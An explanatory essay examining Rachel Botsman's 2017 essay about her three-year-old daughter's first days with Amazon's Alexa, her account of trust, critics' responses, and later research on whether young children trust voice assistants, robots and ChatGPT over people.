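# Rachel Botsman's "Co-Parenting With Alexa": children's trust in voice assistants

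## The essay and the home experiment it describes

"Co-Parenting With Alexa" is an essay by Rachel Botsman, a writer and lecturer on trust, that The New York Times published in October 2017. It describes the first days her three-year-old daughter spent with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Botsman let the child talk to the device more or less as she liked, watched, and then put it away in a closet. From this one episode, she argued more broadly that people have begun to trust machines to decide things as well as to do them, and that children quickly give this trust to a product that serves a company.

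A voice assistant is software that answers spoken questions and carries out spoken commands. A smart speaker is the household device through which people hear it. Alexa is the assistant and the Amazon Echo is the speaker, though Botsman, like most people, often uses "Alexa" for both. *Rachel Botsman*, a blog post about the essay, explained the Echo to readers who had never met one: a black cylinder about ten inches high, with its own internet connection, that could play music, tell the weather and buy merchandise. Purchases needed a confirmation. Information Today brought this up in connection with a story from January 2017, in which a television broadcast supposedly set off Echos across San Diego and had them trying to order dollhouses. (The fact-checking site Snopes doubted that it happened.)

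Small children were already using voice assistants. MIT Technology Review's *Growing Up with Alexa* (2017) described the writer's four-year-old niece, whose home had four Echo Dots, a smaller model of the Echo, including one in her bedroom. The girl told Alexa to play a song called "It's Raining Tacos" and danced around the room to it. Botsman, who studies trust for a living, was observing her own household, which was newer to the device.

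### Botsman's idea of trust

Botsman's first book, *What's Mine Is Yours*, was about what came to be called the sharing economy, and it opened with Airbnb. In Futures Podcast's *Trust Shift w/ Rachel Botsman*, she recalled that her editor advised against that opening, saying that strangers would never trust one another enough and the company would soon fail. Her second book, *Who Can You Trust?* (2017), is about the question her editor had raised. She argues that trust used to flow upwards, to experts, regulators and institutions, and now increasingly flows sideways, to strangers and online platforms, which she calls "distributed trust". WNYC's *How Technology Has Changed Who We Trust*, a radio interview about the book, introduced her as a visiting academic at Oxford's Saïd Business School.

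Botsman defines trust as "a confident relationship with the unknown". Many scholars define it by predictability, so that trusting someone means expecting them to do a certain thing. Botsman told Futures Podcast that such definitions leave out vulnerability. She describes risk as the gap between a known state and an unknown one, and trust as what gets a person across it. Someone who already knows how things will turn out therefore doesn't need trust, an objection to the usual definitions that she raised with Time. Her definition also implies that checking is a substitute for trust. She has a friend who describes her marriage as very trusting and who reads her husband's emails. Botsman comments that people who need complete transparency have given up on trust.

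Botsman also thinks that the question "do you trust X?" is almost meaningless until someone adds "to do what?", and that intention is the hardest thing to judge in a person or a machine. Her favourite illustration is the nanny her parents hired when she was about five. The nanny was competent, reliable and perhaps even fond of the children, but turned out to be running a large drugs ring in north London, and the family car served as the getaway car in a bank robbery. Botsman told the story in *The trust shift*, a Sydney Business Insights podcast interview, and said her parents had suffered from an illusion of information, meaning that they thought they knew enough. She came to see Alexa in a similar way, as a helper in the home that does its job well while also serving other purposes.

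### A few days with an Echo

In Gulf News' *Co-parenting with Alexa the robot*, the syndicated text of the essay, Botsman begins by introducing her daughter, Grace, to the speaker. She tells Grace that it is a bit like Apple's Siri, but smarter, and that she can ask it anything. Grace says hello, gives her name and asks whether it will rain. Alexa replies that it is 60 degrees and won't rain. This is the device's only reply in the essay.

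Over the next hour, Grace learns that Alexa can play the music from the film *Sing*, tell jokes, do sums and give facts. She asks what brown horses eat. Then she says "Alexa, shut up", looks a little sheepish, and asks her mother whether it is all right to be rude to Alexa. Botsman wonders whether Grace thinks the speaker has feelings.

The next morning, Alexa is the first "person" (the quotation marks are Botsman's) Grace greets when she comes into the kitchen. Grace has also worked out that she can use the device to buy things, "or at least try to", as Botsman puts it. She says, "Alexa, buy me blueberries." Botsman adds that Grace has no idea there is a giant retailer behind the helpful voice.

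After a few paragraphs about machines that make decisions, the essay returns to the experiment on Day 3, when Grace asks, "Alexa, what should I do today?" Before long she asks whether to wear the pink dress or the sparkly one. Botsman says she watched with some trepidation. The dress question leads her to discuss the Echo Look, a new Amazon camera that rated outfits, and then a small MIT study of children and talking machines. The essay ends with Alexa in the closet and Botsman's reasons for stopping. She saw few checks to keep a child from handing trust to a device, and few tools to help a child judge its advice. She also considered it her job as Grace's mother to teach her how to decide what to wear and, later, how to make more important decisions.

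### Publication and a second telling

The essay had reached readers by 8 October 2017, when Bill Hibbard wrote a letter about it to the editor of the New York Times. The newspaper did not print the letter, and he posted it online (Hibbard, 2017, *Co-Parenting With Alexa*). The New York Times News Service supplied the essay to other papers. The Gulf News version has a new headline, British spelling and a price in dirhams for the Echo Look, but otherwise seems faithful. Bloggers and letter-writers quoted the opening paragraphs, the two questions about what to do and what to wear, and the closing paragraph. Their quotations match the syndicated text except in spelling and punctuation.

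According to the note printed under it, the essay was "adapted" from *Who Can You Trust?*, which was then about to come out, so the newspaper's wording may differ from the book's. *Growing Up with AI*, a post about the essay on the blog The Frailest Thing, calls it an excerpt. The essay's subject fits the book's discussion of whether people can trust algorithms, which the host of Futures Podcast named as one of the chapters that excited him most.

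Botsman also told the story aloud, to Sydney Business Insights, and it came out a little differently.

| Detail | Essay | Podcast interview |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's age | Three | Three and a half |
| The invitation | She can ask Alexa anything she wants | She can do anything she wants with Alexa |
| Siri | Botsman makes the comparison | Grace's first question is whether Alexa is like Siri |
| Blueberries | Grace tries to order them; no word of a delivery | A "massive box" arrives the next day |
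| Clothes | On Day 3 or soon after, Grace asks Alexa to choose between two dresses | The day after the delivery, Grace stands in front of Alexa and asks what to wear |

Most of these differences are what one would expect in a family story told many times, and it doesn't matter whether Grace was three or three and a half. The difference in the blueberry story is bigger. In print, Grace tries to order them and Botsman doesn't give the outcome, but in the interview they are delivered. If a box did arrive, somebody must have confirmed the purchase, and Botsman doesn't say who in either version. It could have been Grace, if a spoken yes was enough. Still, the episode shows how well Grace could use the device and how easily a child could spend money through it. It is very little evidence of whether she trusted the device's judgement, since she already knew what she wanted.

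### What Botsman saw and what she concluded

The word "trust" can mean three things that are easily confused. Believing an answer means accepting what a source says as true. Delegating a choice means asking a source to decide something one could decide oneself. Deference means accepting the answer or the choice without checking it or weighing it against anything else.

Grace's case is enough to show that a three-year-old may ask a smart speaker to pick her clothes within days of first using one, without anyone suggesting that question. Botsman goes further, writing that she watched her daughter "gaily hand her decisions over". To judge that claim, we would need to know what Alexa replied and which dress Grace put on, and Botsman reports neither. People of all ages ask for an opinion and then do what they were going to do anyway. Grace seems likely to do the same, since her mother says in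 the essay that she dislikes being told what to wear, and in the interview that she loves picking her clothes.

There is even less evidence about whether Grace believes what Alexa tells her. The family already knew the only answer we hear, which was about the rain; Botsman told Sydney Business Insights that "we knew it was not going to rain that day". Nobody in the essay catches Alexa in a mistake, and Alexa and a parent never tell Grace different things. Without a mistake or disagreement of that kind, an observer can't tell whether a child believes whatever the device says or has simply had no reason yet to doubt it.

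The questions may also have more ordinary explanations. In the same interview, Botsman interpreted her daughter's early questions about the weather and requests for songs as a way of testing what the speaker could do. "What should I wear?" could be another test. It could also partly reflect the three-year-old's trust in her mother, who had introduced the speaker as smarter than Siri and told her to ask it anything.

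The "shut up" episode is also ambiguous, and Botsman carefully asks, rather than asserts, whether Grace thought the speaker had feelings. Grace may have thought so, but she may equally have known that "shut up" wasn't allowed at home and wanted to find out whether the rule applied to the speaker. Either way, she took the problem to her mother rather than to Alexa, which doesn't quite fit the picture of a child transferring her trust to a machine.

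Botsman writes that Grace handed over her trust "quickly". Retellings in which the child trusts Alexa "without question" are stronger than anything in the text, and they turn a remark about speed into a claim about deference. Even "quickly" is hard to judge without knowing how fast a three-year-old comes to trust a new babysitter or a talking toy. Botsman has since partly answered this, telling Thought Economics that the capacity to trust is innate and that distrust is often a learned behaviour which starts to set in around the age of four. If that is right, Grace was young enough to warm quickly to almost anything friendly, and her speed with Alexa is weak evidence about machines in particular. It might still be a reason to worry, because a child who has not yet learned to distrust is exposed to whatever an adult puts on the kitchen counter, and Alexa could take orders for goods.

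Botsman wasn't claiming to do science, so none of this makes her essay bad science. She calls the episode a "small experiment, with my daughter as the guinea pig", and uses it, as essayists do, to make a general worry vivid. But she also generalizes from Grace to "the next generation", which a few days with one child can't support.

Botsman's own definition of trust raises a more interesting difficulty. If trust is a confident relationship with the unknown, then the amount of trust involved depends on how much is unknown and how much could go wrong. In TED's *How to trust in times of uncertainty (w/ Rachel Botsman)* (2025), Botsman likewise says that people need more trust when there is more risk. Choosing between a pink dress and a sparkly one carries very little risk, so by this measure it needed hardly any trust. The large unknown was what Amazon wanted from the exchange. Grace, unlike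 Botsman, didn't know Amazon existed, so it is hard to see how she could have had any relationship with that unknown, let alone a confident one. When the Sydney Business Insights interviewer asked Botsman why we assume that machines will behave ethically, she wondered whether it was an assumption, a desire, or "just a lack of thought". For a three-year-old the last of these seems the most likely, and it is a different problem from misplaced trust. An adult who trusts the wrong machine can be shown the company's motives and may think again, whereas a small child would first need to learn that a voice can have a company behind it.

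## Trusting a machine to decide: the argument and the responses

Botsman tells the story of Grace to make an argument, but she scatters the parts of it through the story. In order, they are roughly as follows.

1. For generations, people trusted machines only to perform. Her examples in Gulf News are a washing machine, which people trust to clean clothes, and a cash machine, which they trust to dispense money.
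2. People now also trust machines to decide what to do and when to do it.
3. Children hand decisions to machines quickly, and few checks stand in their way.
4. The machine giving the advice serves a company that wants to sell things.
5. Children will therefore have to learn when to trust code, and for now a parent should keep the job of teaching them to decide.

Botsman expects children to let machines make bigger decisions for them as they grow up, from whether to have mac and cheese or a "green bowl" for dinner to whom to date. She thinks the question will eventually change from whether people should trust robots to whether they trust them too much.

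### Four kinds of trust in one question

In Botsman's argument, "trust" can mean believing an answer, delegating a choice, obeying an instruction, or treating the device as a person. Grace's question about the pink dress and the sparkly one shows how the four differ.

| Kind of trust | What it would look like with the dresses | What the essay documents |
|---|---|---|
| Believing an answer | Alexa says the sparkly dress is prettier, and Grace thinks so too | Nothing either way |
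| Delegating a choice | Grace wants Alexa to pick, and lets the pick stand | She asks; we never learn the outcome |
| Obeying an instruction | Alexa tells Grace, unasked, to put on the pink dress, and she does | Nothing; Grace gives all the orders |
| Treating the device as a person | Grace asks because she thinks Alexa has taste, or feelings | Some signs, such as the morning greeting and the worry about rudeness |

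A child can let a machine choose, obey it, trust its judgement or think of it as a person, and can do any one of these without the others. People who toss a coin let it choose without trusting its judgement. Drivers obey traffic lights without thinking of them as people. One child in the MIT study that Botsman cites called Alexa "she" but still doubted her, and suggested asking "the other Alexa."

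Children can also treat a device as a person in some ways but not others. Hannah, the four-year-old in MIT Technology Review, said that Alexa was "a kind of robot" and that robots aren't people, but also that Alexa could be happy or sad. She thought she had to be nice to it but wasn't sure why. So we can infer little from Grace's cheerful greeting in the kitchen about whether she would take the speaker's advice.

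Botsman's argument mainly needs delegation, with enough deference that the machine's answer changes what the child does.

### Machines that decided before Alexa

The claim that people used to trust machines only to perform is questionable, since a thermostat decides when to light the boiler. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* describes how cockpit instruments first sharpened the pilot's senses, then suggested corrections to altitude or heading, and finally, with the autopilot, made the corrections while the pilot supervised. Botsman more or less concedes the point in interviews. She told Sydney Business Insights that people who use Netflix are already outsourcing the decision about what to watch, and that "we've kind of been training for this". On Futures Podcast she said that people already trust algorithms to make decisions without being conscious of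 it.

The premise oversimplifies the history, but there is a good reply to this objection. A thermostat holds a temperature that someone in the house chose, and an autopilot holds a course that the crew chose, so these machines only decide how to reach a goal that a person has set. A child who asks Alexa "What should I do today?" is asking it to choose the goal.

Botsman makes her own version of this reply. She told Futures Podcast that it is easy to check whether a machine performs, because the car either starts or it doesn't. Once a machine makes decisions for people, they have to trust the intentions behind those decisions, which are hard to assess. I think this is the stronger form of her argument, but it relies more on the fourth premise than the second, because if the problem is intentions, a machine that makes decisions is worrying mostly because of whom it works for.

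The Echo in Botsman's kitchen had no camera, so it couldn't see either dress, and any verdict it gave would have been essentially a guess. Her example of a machine that does judge clothes is the Echo Look, which Grace never used in the essay. Talking to Sydney Business Insights, Botsman imagined the Look telling her daughter that her shoes didn't go with her outfit and offering to order another pair. A device like that would judge clothes, and its seller would have a commercial interest in the judgment. But this scenario is a forecast, and the essay doesn't separate it from what happened in the kitchen.

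### Delegating, or playing?

When Grace asked Alexa about the dresses, she had already narrowed the choice to the pink one and the sparkly one, so either answer would put her in a dress she had picked herself. Parents keep similar control when they let a toddler choose between two acceptable options. Three-year-olds also ask their dolls what they would like for tea, and nobody thinks they are letting the dolls decide. "What should I do today?" is more open and closer to real delegation, but even then a child may just enjoy getting a reply.

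The best defence of Botsman is that small children practise through play, so a habit of asking Alexa could form in play and last after the game has lost its appeal. Kaveri Subrahmanyam, a developmental psychologist at California State University, Los Angeles, raised a similar concern with MIT Technology Review two months before the essay. She doubted that ordering Alexa around would make older children bossy, but wondered whether "digital butlers" would leave children less able to do things for themselves. She said this was something to watch for without being paranoid. In 2017 the Echo was too new for anyone to have followed such a habit into adolescence.

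In an unprinted letter, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin predicted that children who ask Alexa what to wear will grow up to ask it whom to vote for and whether to regulate the AI industry. "Enjoy free choice while it lasts," he wrote. He gives no reason to think that a habit formed over dresses carries over to elections, and many people who let a friend choose the restaurant would be offended if the friend chose their candidate. His example about regulation is stronger, because Alexa's maker would have a direct stake in the answer. It illustrates Botsman's fourth premise better than the choice between two dresses can.

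### Autonomy, identity and a place in childhood

The essay drew few responses, most of them friendly. Besides Hibbard's letter, which applauded Botsman for putting the device away, there were a few blog posts. In his post *Rachel Botsman*, Anthony Picciano took her point to be that children will come to see such devices as "natural companions", and he expected a new phase once Alexas had humanoid features. His reading is about treating a device as a person and largely leaves out her point about decisions. The one comment on his post observed that Isaac Asimov, in his fiction, hadn't foreseen data-mining corporations controlling the robot's side of the conversation.

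None of this amounts to a controversy, though the subject had a large potential audience. Amazon had sold 15 million Echos by September 2017, according to a Fortune (2017) commentary published the month after Botsman's essay. The commentary, which was about the general move from text to voice on the internet, complained that Alexa was "making us dumber and taking our choices away".

The philosopher Mark White took the argument furthest, in a passage that The Frailest Thing quotes. He says it wouldn't matter so much if people gave up only their choices of songs and TV shows, but he fears that the next generation will have enough faith in the "wisdom" of technology to give up far more. He also fears that individual identity and authenticity will decline as other parties, who may be serving their own interests, make more of people's decisions.

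White describes two harms. A person could lose authorship of her life even if the machine advised her perfectly and honestly, and the machine could also steer her towards what suits the company. The Conversation's *The existential case for ditching Alexa and other AI* (2018) addresses the loss of authorship, starting from Jean-Paul Sartre's view that each person is the lone author of their decisions. On that view, people who give up responsibility for their decisions also give up their freedom.

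However, taking advice is an ordinary part of making decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a philosophical paper, notes that people usually associate loss of autonomy with coercion, brainwashing or impairment. It suggests that a machine's recommendations may be closer to word of mouth than to any of these. Some, such as health recommendations that fit a person's real interests, might add to autonomy. Botsman has some sympathy with this view. On Futures Podcast she complained that people "go negative so quickly" about algorithms, which might make better decisions than humans do.

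White's worry also needs adjusting for age. Adults already make most of a three-year-old's decisions, so she has little autonomy to give up. But she could lose practice at choosing, and clothes are one of the few things a child that young gets to choose. This is a more modest worry than the decline of the individual, and closer to what Botsman wrote in her last paragraph.

L. M. Sacasas, who wrote the post on The Frailest Thing, was "ambivalent" about White's appeal to authenticity. He argued that nobody's identity forms in isolation from other people or from tools, so keeping the self free of technology is the wrong ideal. He preferred to ask which technologies are used, in what circumstances and for what purposes. His questions about Alexa included what conversations it would displace, how it would affect a child's imagination and language, and whether parents would offload their attentiveness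 onto it. He suspected that the things assistants do well, such as answering simple questions, may be bad for children, and that assistants are poor at the rich engagement children need most. He concluded that the burden of proof should shift, so that a technology "must earn its place in our children's lives".

Sacasas's response seems to me the most useful, because most of the objections to Botsman don't apply to it. It doesn't matter to him whether Grace was delegating or playing, or whether she believed Alexa. If an hour with the speaker replaced an hour of talk with her mother, that would be a loss either way. The weakness is that he doesn't say how a new technology could earn a place in children's lives. Picture books and the radio didn't have to pass a test, and a strict enough burden of proof would keep out nearly anything new.

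The researchers quoted in MIT Technology Review were calmer, although they spoke before the essay appeared. Elizabeth Vandewater of the University of Texas at Austin rejected the idea that families would be talking and reading all the time if they turned the technology off. "I just don't believe that," she said. That is a fair challenge to Sacasas's question about displacement, since it matters what the smart speaker displaces. She also wondered whether children like Hannah, who asked Alexa for the time and date, might get a sense of minutes and calendar days earlier.

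Cynthia Breazeal, of the MIT Media Lab, said that children have long attributed human traits to technology. She thought designers could make assistants that encourage people to treat one another better. She had a commercial interest, as cofounder of a company developing a home robot. These researchers disagreed with Botsman less than it seems, because they were mostly discussing manners, learning and distraction. Only Subrahmanyam came close to addressing who decides, and she was the one who advised keeping watch.

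### What the closet can teach

Botsman writes that children will need to know "where and when" to trust computer code, but she puts Alexa in a closet, which seems an odd way to teach them this. Children learn that a source is unreliable partly by noticing its mistakes, and they can't do that once it has been put away. Hannah had begun to discover Alexa's limits. It didn't recognise her requests for music from *Moana*, however loudly and slowly she repeated them, and it needed a keyword before it would respond, so she couldn't talk to it quite as she would to a person. More recently, Czopek (2025), in *How to talk to your children about AI chatbots and their safety*, reports that specialists in adolescent psychiatry and psychology recommend open and continuing discussion, along with limits like those parents might set for smartphones.

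Botsman has a decent defence because Grace was three. Advice from specialists in adolescence doesn't transfer neatly to a child who, as her mother says, can't yet read a book, and postponing Alexa is different from banning it. But putting Alexa in the closet suits one of the essay's two lessons much better than the other. Grace can learn to choose a dress by choosing dresses with her mother nearby, without a smart speaker, but she will need to use a machine at some point to learn when to trust one.

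Botsman's later experience with her son's phone suggests that parents who delay giving a child a device still have most of the teaching to do. She told TED in 2025 that her 13-year-old son had only just got a phone and that the family had been among the last to hold out. Within six months she was hearing views from him that she was sure hadn't come from his parents. This is another anecdote from one household, and she acknowledged that his age was part of the reason.

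### From Alexa to AI

Botsman has kept the distinction between doing and deciding but made it more gradual. In the TED interview she described a slope, using cars as her example. Drivers trust an ordinary car to start and its indicator to light up. With parking assistance, they begin to trust the car's spatial judgement over their own, and a fully autonomous car has to make decisions when the risks are high. Thermostats and autopilots fit this version better, because they sit somewhere along the slope. She also said that people now find it hard to tell whether they are trusting "a who versus a what", and that with a "what" they should ask who is behind it, as her essay had done with Alexa.

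Botsman's view of machines as companions has changed more. In the Sydney Business Insights interview, she said she worried that her daughter would fall in love with a bot. In 2025, she told TED that she had wanted to believe AI was incapable of empathy but had been rethinking that. She said AI can recognize a feeling and respond suitably without feeling anything itself, which may help in medicine, where practitioners burn out from absorbing other people's distress. She would leave physical presence and deeper connection to humans.

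In an interview with Masters of Scale, a business podcast, Botsman said that people now trust technology to create as well as to decide. When a machine merely performs, she said, people need to judge its capability, meaning its competence and reliability. When it decides or creates, they also need to judge its character, including its integrity, much as they would with a person. The host asked what she would tell an AI company that wanted its customers' trust. She replied that "too much trust is the problem", and proposed sorting a product's uses by how much people trust it and how much it deserves that trust. The dangerous uses are those where trust is high and trustworthiness is low.

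This scheme works rather well for the kitchen in 2017. Alexa could look up a weather forecast but couldn't see the dresses, so it was reasonable to trust it about rain but not about clothes, even if the choice of clothes mattered little. The scheme makes "trust Alexa" a separate question for each task, as Botsman's account of trust already required. But it depends on someone honestly assessing how trustworthy the machine is at each task, and Botsman was offering it to the companies that sell the machines.

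## Do children believe what voice assistants tell them?

Botsman's essay relies on one piece of research about children, a small MIT study called *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* (2017), by Druga, Breazeal and colleagues. She reports that almost 80% of the children thought Alexa told the truth, but the study is weaker evidence of children's trust than that figure suggests.

The researchers invited 26 children to play with four devices: Alexa on an Echo Dot, Google Home, a chatbot app called Julie, and Cozmo, a small toy robot with wheels and animated eyes. Twelve of the children were three or four years old, and fourteen were between six and ten. They played with one device for 15 minutes and then moved on to another. After each session they answered ten questions about the device. Each question showed two monsters with different beliefs, and the child put a sticker closer to the monster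 he or she agreed with. Four children lost focus and didn't finish.

Botsman gives the number of children as 27 rather than 26. She probably got that number from *Kids, AI devices, and intelligent toys*, a blog post in which two of the researchers, Druga and Williams, previewed their results and also gave 27. This discrepancy matters less than the 80% figure. The paper's text says only that most participants found the devices friendly and trustworthy, and the ratings of truthfulness appear only in its charts. Whatever the exact share was, it can't describe all 26 children, because each tried only some of the devices.

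The ratings of intelligence show how few children took part. Among the younger ones, 60% thought Alexa was not as smart as they were, 20% thought it was smarter, and 20% were neutral. These percentages are all multiples of 20, which suggests a group of five, so the 60% would be three children. All of the older children who rated Alexa thought it was smarter than they were, but there were probably only five to seven of them. If so, "almost 80%" of everyone who rated Alexa would be eight or nine children.

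The children closest to Grace's age were the least impressed by Alexa, possibly because they had trouble getting the talking devices to understand them. Their reaction shows that a child can consider a device honest without thinking it knows much.

Some of the older children tested the devices rather than deferring to them. Violet, who was seven and knew a lot about sloths, asked both Alexa and Google Home about them. Only Google answered, so she decided that it was "a little bit smarter". Other children asked a device the same question several times to see whether the answer would change.

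### Sceptical children in 2019

Two years after the essay, MIT Technology Review reported on research in which children trusted people more than the internet. Judith Danovitch of the University of Louisville and two colleagues had run a selective trust study, in which children choose which of several sources to ask or believe, with five- to eight-year-olds in China. One question was how many days Mars takes to go round the sun. The children were told that the answer was 600 according to the internet and 700 according to their teacher. (The correct answer is 687.) They overwhelmingly believed the teacher, and would do so even when the teacher was wrong. They also preferred other children to the internet, although they realized that their friends knew about as much as they did.

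Danovitch's explanation was that children find the internet and voice assistants hard to grasp, whereas trusting a person comes naturally. That may be right, but "the internet" in this experiment was only a name attached to an answer, and a speaker that a child has talked to every day for a year is much less abstract.

Silvia Lovato of Northwestern University studied American children of about the same age and found them sceptical of voice assistants and inventive in testing them. They liked to ask about unicorns and other fantasy creatures. Assistants often answer such questions with "I don't know", which made them seem less trustworthy to the children.

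Danovitch once overheard her son, then four, asking Siri what colour shirt he was wearing. She thought he was testing the limits of Siri's knowledge, which she has found in her research that children often do at about that age. Grace was a year younger, but her question about the dresses may have been the same kind of test.

### Later studies favour the machine

In most of the studies from the 2020s, children choose the machine over a person, at least for facts. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) asked 30 children aged five and six whether they wanted to learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo or from a person, and the children preferred the Echo. But when the Echo and the person contradicted each other, the children showed no significant preference for either answer. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest preference, but the result suggests that children may enjoy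 asking a smart speaker without trusting its answers more than a person's.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, found that children also trusted what voice assistants told them more than what people told them. Six-year-olds did so more than four- and five-year-olds. The researchers gave the same tasks to adults, who trusted the assistants even more than the children did. This counts against the view that such trust is a weakness of small children or peculiar to the next generation.

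Danovitch's later work moved from the internet in general to particular devices and services. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (2022), Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch compared an unfamiliar voice assistant with a person, looking at which one children trusted and what they remembered. In *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions about the past, present, and future* (2025), they asked 164 children aged seven to ten whether Google or a person would give the better answer.

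Lauren Girouard (who had published as Girouard-Hallam) and Susan Gelman summed up their research in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (November 2026). They write that by the age of seven, children often prefer technological sources to peers, teachers and other adults for science facts, current events and even predictions about the future. The preference for predictions is the most worrying, because children can look up tomorrow's weather but can't look up the answer to many other questions about the future.

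The strongest sign of uncritical belief comes from *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants, Teachers, and Peers?* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Over Zoom, the researchers showed photographs of Alexa, Siri and Google Home to 143 children aged four to six, and used whichever assistant each child knew best. An experimenter asked whether the child would rather ask that assistant or another child a question, such as how fish breathe underwater. The experimenter then read out an explanation from each. One was informative (fish take in water through their gills) and the other was circular (fish breathe under the water and don't live on land). For half of the children, the assistant always gave the informative explanations, and for the other half the peer did.

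The children preferred the assistant to the peer, both for asking questions and for getting explanations, and the quality of the explanations made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, with 167 children, a teacher replaced the peer, and the children again preferred the assistant.

If children pick Alexa's circular explanation over another child's good one, they seem to be deferring to Alexa. But the experimenter asked whose explanation they *liked*, and they may have liked Alexa's answer because they like Alexa. The circular explanations were uninformative but not false, so a child who picked one hadn't accepted an error. Choosing to ask Alexa may not show deference either, since most adults would also ask Alexa before a five-year-old how fish breathe.

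### When the machine makes mistakes

Several experiments with children close to Grace's age test how a child reacts when the machine gets something wrong, which Botsman couldn't test in her essay.

*Living in a digital ecology* is the most relevant study because it included voice assistants. The researchers assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, on average just over four years old, to a voice assistant, a robot or a person that was either accurate or inaccurate, and then tested whether the children would learn new words from it. Whether the children trusted a machine depended on its past accuracy. They were generally more inclined to trust people.

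Researchers in Singapore found something similar with children aged three to five and Nao, a humanoid robot. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the children were more willing to accept new information from an informant that had been accurate before, and the younger ones were more forgiving of an inaccurate human.

At Concordia University in Montreal, a woman misnamed familiar objects in front of three- and five-year-olds, while a Nao robot named them correctly. The woman and the robot then gave different made-up names to unfamiliar objects, and the five-year-olds tended to accept the robot's names. The New Daily's *Who kids trust robots or humans* (2023) reports that they did so again when the researchers replaced Nao with Cozmo, which looks more like a small truck than a person. In a separate task, described in The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent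 robots, or incompetent humans?*, the five-year-olds mostly said that robots have only mechanical parts inside, while the three-year-olds gave them biological parts too. A child can therefore believe a machine without anthropomorphizing it, or attributing human traits to it.

Three-year-olds seem to find it harder than five-year-olds to trust a robot over a person. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) found in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* that three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to endorse a competent robot over an incompetent human, while five-year-olds prioritized accuracy.

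Not all the robot studies agree. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports on an experiment in which children aged three to six preferred the robot when both sources had been reliable, although the older ones leaned more towards the human. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, 168 children aged four to seven played a word-guessing game with a robot or human partner who answered well at first and then gave a run of wrong answers. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children or a comparison group of adults did, and became even more sceptical after the errors. The studies of voice assistants suggest that trust grows with age, so there is no simple relationship between age and trust.

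Overall, this evidence counts against the idea that a three-year-old will believe whatever a machine says. It is less reassuring about voice assistants at home, where children mostly ask about things they don't know. The children could tell that the woman at Concordia was wrong because she misnamed things they already knew. A three-year-old who hears a wrong answer about what horses eat may not be able to tell, and so would have no reason to trust the assistant less.

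### A parent against ChatGPT

In most of these experiments, the human was a stranger or a made-up child. In a study published in September 2026, Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues instead compared the machine with the child's own mother or father. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the study in detail.

A study at Uppsala University in Sweden included 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child could use a smartphone to talk to a parent in a nearby room and an iPad to talk to ChatGPT in voice mode. The child first chatted with the AI for about five minutes and saw a short demonstration. The child was then given 21 questions, seven of each of three types, and chose whether the parent or the AI would answer each one. The microphones were muted between turns, so neither the parent nor the AI could detect when the child chose the other.

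The researchers scored each type of question from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to +7, for a child who always chose the AI.

| Type of question | Example | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How far is it to the moon? | +2.23 | +2.09 |
| Other people | What does it mean if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing? | +2.74 | +2.83 |
| The child's own life | What was my first word? | −2.60 | −4.26 |

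A score of +2.23 means the children chose the AI for between four and five of the seven questions on average, so they favoured it but still sometimes chose their parents. On questions about their own lives, the eight-year-olds chose the parent between five and six times out of seven.

The researchers had expected children to trust the AI more on facts and parents more on personal questions. They had made no prediction about questions that involve interpreting other people. Children trusted the AI slightly more on these than on facts, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had found children more willing to ask voice assistants about nature than about social matters. The results may differ because ChatGPT can hold a conversation about a puzzling stare in a way that an older voice assistant couldn't.

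Of the 70 children, 82% said the AI could make mistakes, as did 94% of the eight-year-olds. "Yes, he just lied," one six-year-old said. Yet 51% said the AI knew the most about things, while 23% named their parents, and only one eight-year-old thought a parent knew more. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." The older children trusted the AI more, relative to their parents, while being more aware that it could be wrong. The researchers call this a "developmental paradox," but it doesn't seem very paradoxical, since people also consult encyclopedias and doctors knowing they can be wrong.

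The study has limits, most of which its authors list. They tested one AI system in one Swedish university city, and the two age groups took part at different times. The children had a chance to get to know the AI just before the test, which may have made it more tempting, and it may also have been new to them. Nobody asked them why they chose as they did. Because only one source answered each question, the experiment measured whom the children wanted to ask, not whether they believed the answer or what they would have done if their mother had disagreed.

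### Why the findings differ

Children may have become less sceptical of voice assistants between 2019 and 2026. Assistants have improved, and Haber and colleagues cite a survey in which 41% of American children had a smart speaker at home, more than in 2020. But the experiments also differ in almost everything else, including the age of the children, the device, the type of question and the human alternative, so their different results may have other causes.

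Whether children trust a chatbot can depend a lot on the alternative. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged seven to fourteen whether they would trust a doctor or a chatbot with health questions. The children chose the doctor in 98% of their responses.

| Study | Ages | Machine | Human alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danovitch and colleagues, reported by MIT Technology Review | 5–8 | "The internet" | Teacher or peers | Believed the humans |
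| Wojcik and colleagues | 5–6 | Amazon Echo | A person in the experiment | Asked the Echo, believed neither more |
| Li and colleagues | 3–6 | Voice assistant | A person | Trusted the assistant more |
| Haber and colleagues, first experiment | 4–6 | The assistant the child knew best | A peer | Asked and endorsed the assistant |
| Astor and colleagues, reported by SmarterArticles | 6 and 8 | ChatGPT's voice mode | The child's own parent | Asked the AI except about their own lives |
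| Murugavel and Girouard | 7–14 | Chatbot | Doctor | Chose the doctor |

Apart from the stranger results in Haber's experiment, most of these choices are fairly sensible. Children take personal questions to parents, medical ones to doctors and factual ones to devices that can look things up. This suggests that they don't simply defer to machines.

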